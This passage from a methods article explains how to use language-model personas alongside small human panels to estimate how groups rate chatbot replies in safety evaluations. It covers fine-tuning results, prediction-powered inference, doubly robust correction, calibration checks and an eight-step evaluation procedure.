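Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, can improve predictions when the examples include the questions to be predicted. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba, 2026) on some participants' answers and tested it on others' answers to the same questions. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% when the prompt included interviews and surveys. With demographic traits instead, the fine-tuned model reached only 62.2%, so training did not make up for missing information about the person.

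A conventional machine-learning method reached 72.6% without a language model, using demographics and other survey answers. An evaluator who already has many people's answers to a question should try a method like this first.

Safety evaluators usually need predictions for new items, and the evidence there is weaker. Suh and colleagues (2025) trained models on the SubPOP survey data to predict how groups would answer. According to Abels and colleagues, who cite this work, such models do well on questions like those in training but less well on unseen ones. Peng and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers, but it did not beat the ordinary version on their new studies. Centaur, a model other researchers had trained on human behaviour in experiments, did worse than GPT-4.1.

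### The people still have to take part

Interview-based personas for a panel the size of DICES-350, which has 104 raters, would cost about $6,240 at Park and colleagues' rate. Each person would spend roughly three hours on the interview and surveys, enough time to judge 90 real chatbot replies if each takes two minutes. For a single evaluation, paying people to rate the replies is better value. Personas become cheaper only if the evaluator reuses them many times, and they have to remain accurate on each new set of items.

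Rich personas also bring back the recruitment problems that simulation seemed to avoid. People without a high school diploma were supposed to make up 10.6% of Park and colleagues' sample but made up only 2.3%. An evaluator can't build a faithful twin of someone who never agreed to an interview, and inventing a biography for that person brings back the bias that Li and colleagues found. Park and colleagues' participants also agreed only to academic research, so a company could not use their interviews to test a product.

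If people have to take part anyway, the evaluator should collect information from them that closely resembles the final task. For harm ratings, that probably means a sample of their past ratings rather than their life story. A few dozen ratings would show whether someone is strict or lenient, which demographic traits barely predict.

A researcher could test whether more information about each person helps by showing a model 50 of a DICES-350 rater's judgments and having it predict the other 300, then repeating the test with only the rater's demographic traits. The model should also beat a simple formula that combines the rater's average strictness with the other raters' verdicts on each conversation.

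## Correcting simulated answers with a small human panel

An evaluator who recruits people anyway can use their ratings to correct the simulated ones. The standard method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The evaluator collects simulated answers for many cases and human answers for a small random sample of them, where a case is one person judging one reply. The evaluator then estimates the model's bias from the average gap between human and simulated answers in that sample, and adds that gap to the simulated average. The result is right on average however biased the model is, but it is often barely more precise than the human ratings alone.

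### How the correction works

In its simplest form, the estimator is

corrected estimate = average simulated answer over N cases + average of (human − simulated) over the n cases that people rated

In the invented example, 60% of group C would call a reply unsafe, but the model estimates 42%. Suppose the evaluator recruits 100 members of group C, and 61 of them answer "unsafe". The evaluator also writes a persona for each of these people, and the model answers "unsafe" for 44 of the personas. The correction is 61 − 44 = 17 points. If the model answers "unsafe" for 42% of 10,000 other group C personas, the corrected estimate is 42 + 17 = 59%.

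Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, give a more flexible version:

corrected estimate = H − λ × (Sₙ − S_N)

Here H is the human average, Sₙ is the simulated average for the same people, and S_N is the simulated average for the large set. The personas of the 100 recruits answered "unsafe" 2 points more often than group C personas overall, which suggests that the recruits are slightly stricter than their group. The weight λ sets how much of this difference to subtract from H. With λ at 1, the estimate is again 59%. With λ at 0.2, it is 61 − 0.2 × 2 = 60.6%. With λ at 0, the evaluator ignores the model and the estimate is 61%. *PPI++* (2023) shows that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ.

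This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but it has three conditions. The people must be a random sample of the target population, or the evaluator must be able to weight them to match it. The personas in the large set must represent the same population. The evaluator can't use the same human ratings to train the model or choose the prompt, because the gap between simulated and human answers would then look smaller than it is on new cases.

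### What the simulated answers are worth

If the two sets of cases are independent, the variance of the corrected estimate is

variance = (σ_H² − 2λrσ_Hσ_S + λ²σ_S²) / n + λ²σ_S² / N

where σ_H and σ_S are the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers, and r is the correlation between them. With unlimited simulated answers, the last term disappears and the best weight is λ = rσ_H/σ_S. (*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) also ties the best weight closely to this correlation.) Substituting it gives

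variance = (σ_H² / n) × (1 − r²)

The first factor is the variance from the human ratings alone, so n human ratings combined with the simulated answers are as precise as n / (1 − r²) human ratings alone. The table shows this for 100 raters from group C, whose ratings alone have a standard error of 4.9 points.

| Correlation r | Standard error with λ = 1 | Standard error with the best λ | What 100 human ratings are worth |
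|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 points | 4.9 points | 100 |
| 0.2 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 104 |
| 0.43 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 123 |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 156 |

With λ at 1, the correction makes the estimate worse unless the correlation exceeds about 0.5. Tuning λ prevents this, but in a small pilot the evaluator has to estimate λ from noisy data.

Correlations in real tests are mostly low, near the top of the table. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues built from hundreds of survey answers reached 0.20. For harm ratings in DICES, *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of 0.43 for personas run on GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini (OpenAI, 2024). At a correlation of 0.2, simulation saves four of every hundred human ratings, or about eight minutes if each rating takes two minutes.

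Larger studies have also found small gains. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) proposed the mixed-subjects design, in which researchers use prediction-powered inference to choose the best mix of human and simulated participants for a given budget. According to Hullman and colleagues, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to having at most 11,275 human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues gained up to 14% in two large social surveys.

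Generating more simulated answers would hardly have helped. With a finite number N of simulated answers and n human answers, the factor 1 − r² becomes 1 − r² × N/(N + n), so ten simulated answers for each human one already give 91% of the possible reduction in variance.

The gain also depends on what the evaluator is estimating. If every persona in group C has the same prompt, their answers to a single reply differ only at random, so they have zero correlation with real people's answers and the simulation doesn't improve the estimate. Across many replies, a model can predict which ones people will find worse, so the correction is more useful for estimating an average over a test set than for judging one reply.

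The variance formula treats cases as independent. When each person rates many replies, the evaluator should instead calculate the margin of error by resampling raters, as in the proposed DICES test.

### Why each group needs its own raters

A correction calculated from the whole human panel removes the average bias but leaves each group's own bias almost unchanged. In the invented example, the persona panel's total is 0.3 points too high, so the correction lowers every estimate by 0.3 points.

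| Group | True rate of "unsafe" | Persona panel | After the overall correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 33% | 32.7% |
| B | 35% | 36% | 35.7% |
| C | 60% | 42% | 41.7% |

The total is now correct, but the estimate for group C is slightly worse. High overall accuracy doesn't prevent this kind of error. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which simulated labels were 90% accurate, but using them in a regression biased the result by about 30%. The regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

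To remove the bias in the simulated answers for group C, the evaluator needs human ratings from group C. A pilot that recruits in proportion to the population will collect few of them. The next table compares two ways to divide 300 raters among the groups. The estimates use only the human ratings, and the total weights each group by its share of the population.

| Standard error | In proportion (180, 90 and 30 raters) | Equal groups (100 each) |
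|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3.4 points | 4.6 points |
| Group B | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Group C | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| Total | 2.7 | 3.1 |

Equal groups nearly halve the error for group C and add only 0.4 points to the error for the total.

Another option is to fit a regression that predicts the model's error from a rater's traits, then subtract the predicted error from each simulated answer. The estimate for each group can then draw on data from other groups. But as in multilevel regression, this may pull the estimate for a small group with an unusual bias towards the estimates for other groups, leaving much of that bias uncorrected.

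### When the human panel is unrepresentative

Few evaluators can recruit a random sample, and some raters drop out when the content is upsetting. Guerdan and colleagues propose an estimator for this situation:

estimate = average predicted rating in the target population + weighted average of (human − predicted) in the human panel

The predicted rating comes from a model trained on the human ratings, with the persona's rating as one of its inputs. The weights make the panel's raters and content resemble those of the target population. The estimator is doubly robust, meaning it remains valid if either the predictions or the weights are good enough.

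The researchers tested the method on DICES with a deliberately unrepresentative panel. The human ratings came mainly from conversations involving one kind of harm, while the target conversations involved several. The mix of raters also differed from the target, and some ratings were missing.

| Method | Average error | 95% intervals that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Persona ratings alone | 0.34 | 0% |
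| Human ratings alone | 0.10 | 0% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.06 | 1% |
| Doubly robust | 0.02 | 86% |

Ordinary prediction-powered inference failed almost completely because its human sample was not random. The doubly robust method did far better, although its intervals still contained the true value less than 95% of the time. The persona ratings in this comparison were human ratings with errors added, so the first row does not show how a real model performs. In separate tests with ratings from real models, coverage was better for models whose ratings correlated more strongly with human ratings.

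The method still assumes, as ordinary weighting does, that people with the same recorded traits give similar ratings whether or not they join the panel. The evaluator can't check this from the panel alone, and people who volunteer to read abuse could easily be more tolerant of it than others of the same age, race and gender.

### Using old human ratings for new items

Evaluators would save more if they could calibrate a model once and then apply it to new replies. Huang and colleagues, who estimated that GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on US opinion questions, designed their method for this purpose. For a 95% confidence interval, it works as follows:

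1. Collect human and simulated answers to a set of calibration questions similar to the new one.
2. For each possible number of simulated answers k, calculate a confidence interval for every calibration question from its first k simulated answers. Widen the intervals by a fixed factor.
3. Count how often the human average falls outside the interval.
4. Choose the largest k for which this happens on no more than 2.5% of questions, at that size and every smaller one. The limit is 2.5% and not 5% because the human averages contain chance error too.
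5. Use k simulated answers, and the same widening, for the new question.

The interval accounts for the model's error, but it is wide. On a yes-or-no question, a sample of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

The method also needs many calibration questions. In theory, coverage can fall below the 95% target by up to √(2/m), where m is the number of calibration questions. With 200 questions the guarantee is 85%, and with 20 it is only 63%, though actual coverage may be higher. The new question must come from the same pool as the calibration questions, and the guarantee is an average over that pool, so the method could work on most replies and fail on an unusual kind of abuse. Estimates about group C would need calibration answers from group C.

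*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) identifies two further assumptions needed to compare two versions of a system. Surrogacy means that once a person's traits and simulated answer are known, knowing which version they saw doesn't help predict the human answer. Comparability means that the relationship between simulated and human answers is the same in the new test as in the calibration data.

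Surrogacy fails if, for example, a new chatbot apologises before every refusal and simulated raters reward the apology but people don't. An evaluator with human data on past versions can look for such failures by predicting the human ratings from the simulated ones, then checking on held-out data whether the average prediction error is zero for each version. If the average error for any version is clearly not zero, surrogacy is ruled out, provided the prediction model fits well. Passing this check doesn't establish surrogacy for the next version, which may change something that earlier versions did not.

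Persson and colleagues at Spotify applied the method to 417 experiments in which a news site had tested a headline phrased as a question against one that was not. Question headlines reduced the share of people who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini, asked to predict a typical reader's clicks, predicted a reduction of 0.045 points, or 39% of the true effect. Calibration with human data raised this to 0.072 or 0.079 points, depending on the method, which is still only 62% or 68% of the effect. The paper nevertheless describes the gap as closed because the remaining difference is not statistically significant.

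A simulated panel that describes people well can still be poor at predicting how a change will affect them. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) cites a study by Li and Ji of 11 interventions and 59,508 participants, in which prompts that made the simulated answers more realistic did not reliably improve predictions of the interventions' effects. An evaluator who wants to know whether version B is safer than version A should therefore test the simulated panel on known differences between versions.

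### Checks before any human data exist

Some set-ups are poor enough to reject before paying a human panel. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two checks and tests them on nine models that rated how harmful 160 claims would be to particular groups.

One check is whether a model's simulated answers are logically consistent. If its male personas rate a claim 2 out of 6 on average and its female personas rate it 4, its "average person" can't consistently rate it 5. A stricter version requires a single mix of men and women to explain the "average person" ratings on every claim within a topic. The researchers tested 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt across four divisive topics. Only 12 passed the basic check, which required consistency on 80% of claims, and 19 passed the stricter one.

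The other check compares the personas' answers with what experts expect. Men and women should agree that trivial claims such as "A circle is round" are harmless, and should differ on claims about abortion. GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) showed no significant gender gap on either. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a large gap on abortion (3.42 points), but also a 0.45-point gap on the trivial claims. None of the nine models met both expectations.

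In an earlier version of the paper, Neumann and colleagues checked whether simulated ratings were stable across two 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The ratings that male personas gave to claims about Black Americans changed by about 2 points.

A panel can pass both checks and still be inaccurate. The persona panel in the invented example could pass the first because an "average person" at 35% would be logically consistent, and the second because group C objects most, as an expert would expect. Its figure for group C is still 18 points too low. A panel can even pass the second check because of a stereotype, since experts might well expect the gap between women and men that Occhipinti and colleagues found in models but not in people.

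### Uses that don't need a representative panel

Simulated answers can still save time when people will check any findings drawn from them. Before a human study, running personas through the questionnaire can reveal an ambiguous question, a missing answer option or a faulty branch. The evaluator can confirm each problem by reading the questionnaire, so the personas don't need to represent any real population.

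Simulated answers can also suggest what to test. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), about 98% of simulated visitors to a professional network reached the sign-up page, but only about 1% said they would register. The reasons they gave were identity checks and document storage, not the page's layout. Zhu and colleagues present such results from 12 company projects as hypotheses for human testing, and the percentages should not be read as forecasts. In another project, the preferred version of a contract changed when the researchers left out the personas, though they also assembled the prompts differently, which may have contributed.

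Models also tend to produce effects that don't appear in people, so a simulated effect is weak evidence of a real one. Hullman and colleagues cite Cui and colleagues (2025), who used models to replicate 156 studies. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

Simulated raters may be most useful in a safety evaluation for choosing which replies people should review. The evaluator should also send people a random sample of the replies that the personas did not flag. Suppose personas flag 100 of 1,000 replies, and people review all of these and a random 90 of the other 900. They find 40 harmful replies among the flagged ones and 3 among the rest. Because people reviewed one in ten of the unflagged replies, the estimated total is 40 + 3 × 10 = 70, or 7%. Assuming that every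 unflagged reply was safe would give 4%, and the raw share among the reviewed replies would be 23%. The random sample also shows what kinds of harm the personas miss.

### A procedure for a safety evaluation

The size of the human pilot should depend on the cost of a wrong decision. Persson and colleagues express the trade-off as an expected loss, which in simplified form is

expected loss = cost of the pilot + cost of a wrong decision × probability of an error large enough to cause one

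Suppose each rater costs $5, a wrong decision costs $20,000, and the decision will be wrong if the estimate for group C is off by more than 10 points. The table uses only human ratings.

| Raters from group C | Cost of the pilot | Chance of a wrong decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $125 | 31% | $6,300 |
| 100 | $500 | 4% | $1,300 |
| 150 | $750 | 1% | $1,000 |
| 400 | $2,000 | Below 0.01% | $2,000 |

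About 150 raters is the best of these choices. Using simulated answers would let the evaluator recruit six fewer raters for the same precision at a correlation of 0.2, and 54 fewer at 0.6.

The full procedure has eight steps:

1. Define the target population, the groups that matter, the figure to estimate and the decision that depends on it. An example is whether to withhold a chatbot if more than 20% of any group finds its average reply unsafe.
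2. Set the pass marks before seeing any results. A demanding one is an average error of no more than 4 points in every group, which is about what good probability panels achieve. The personas should also beat the unconditioned model in every group, and the correlation with human answers should be high enough to save money. Simulation reduces the number of human ratings needed by a share of r², so saving a quarter of them requires a correlation of 0.5.
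3. Run the checks that need no human data, and drop any set-up that fails.
4. Recruit the human pilot, with enough people in the smallest group for the decision. Screen out careless and bogus respondents, use replies that no model could have seen in training, and have every rater answer every question about the same replies.
5. Choose the model and prompt with one part of the human data, and run the tests on the rest. Compare averages, response spread and the links between answers within each group. Use the agreement between two halves of the human panel as the ceiling.
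6. Correct or abandon. If the panel passes, apply the tuned correction separately to each group and check that the corrected interval is narrower than the human-only one. If it fails, report the human ratings alone and keep the personas for choosing items.
7. Publish the human-only, simulated and corrected estimates side by side for each group. Include the number of raters, how they were recruited, the correlation, the value of λ and the pass marks, in addition to the items on the reporting checklist.
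8. Repeat the tests when the model, the prompt, the kind of content or the target population changes. Keep a private set of rated replies for this purpose, and add new human ratings regularly, because people's views of what is harmful change too.
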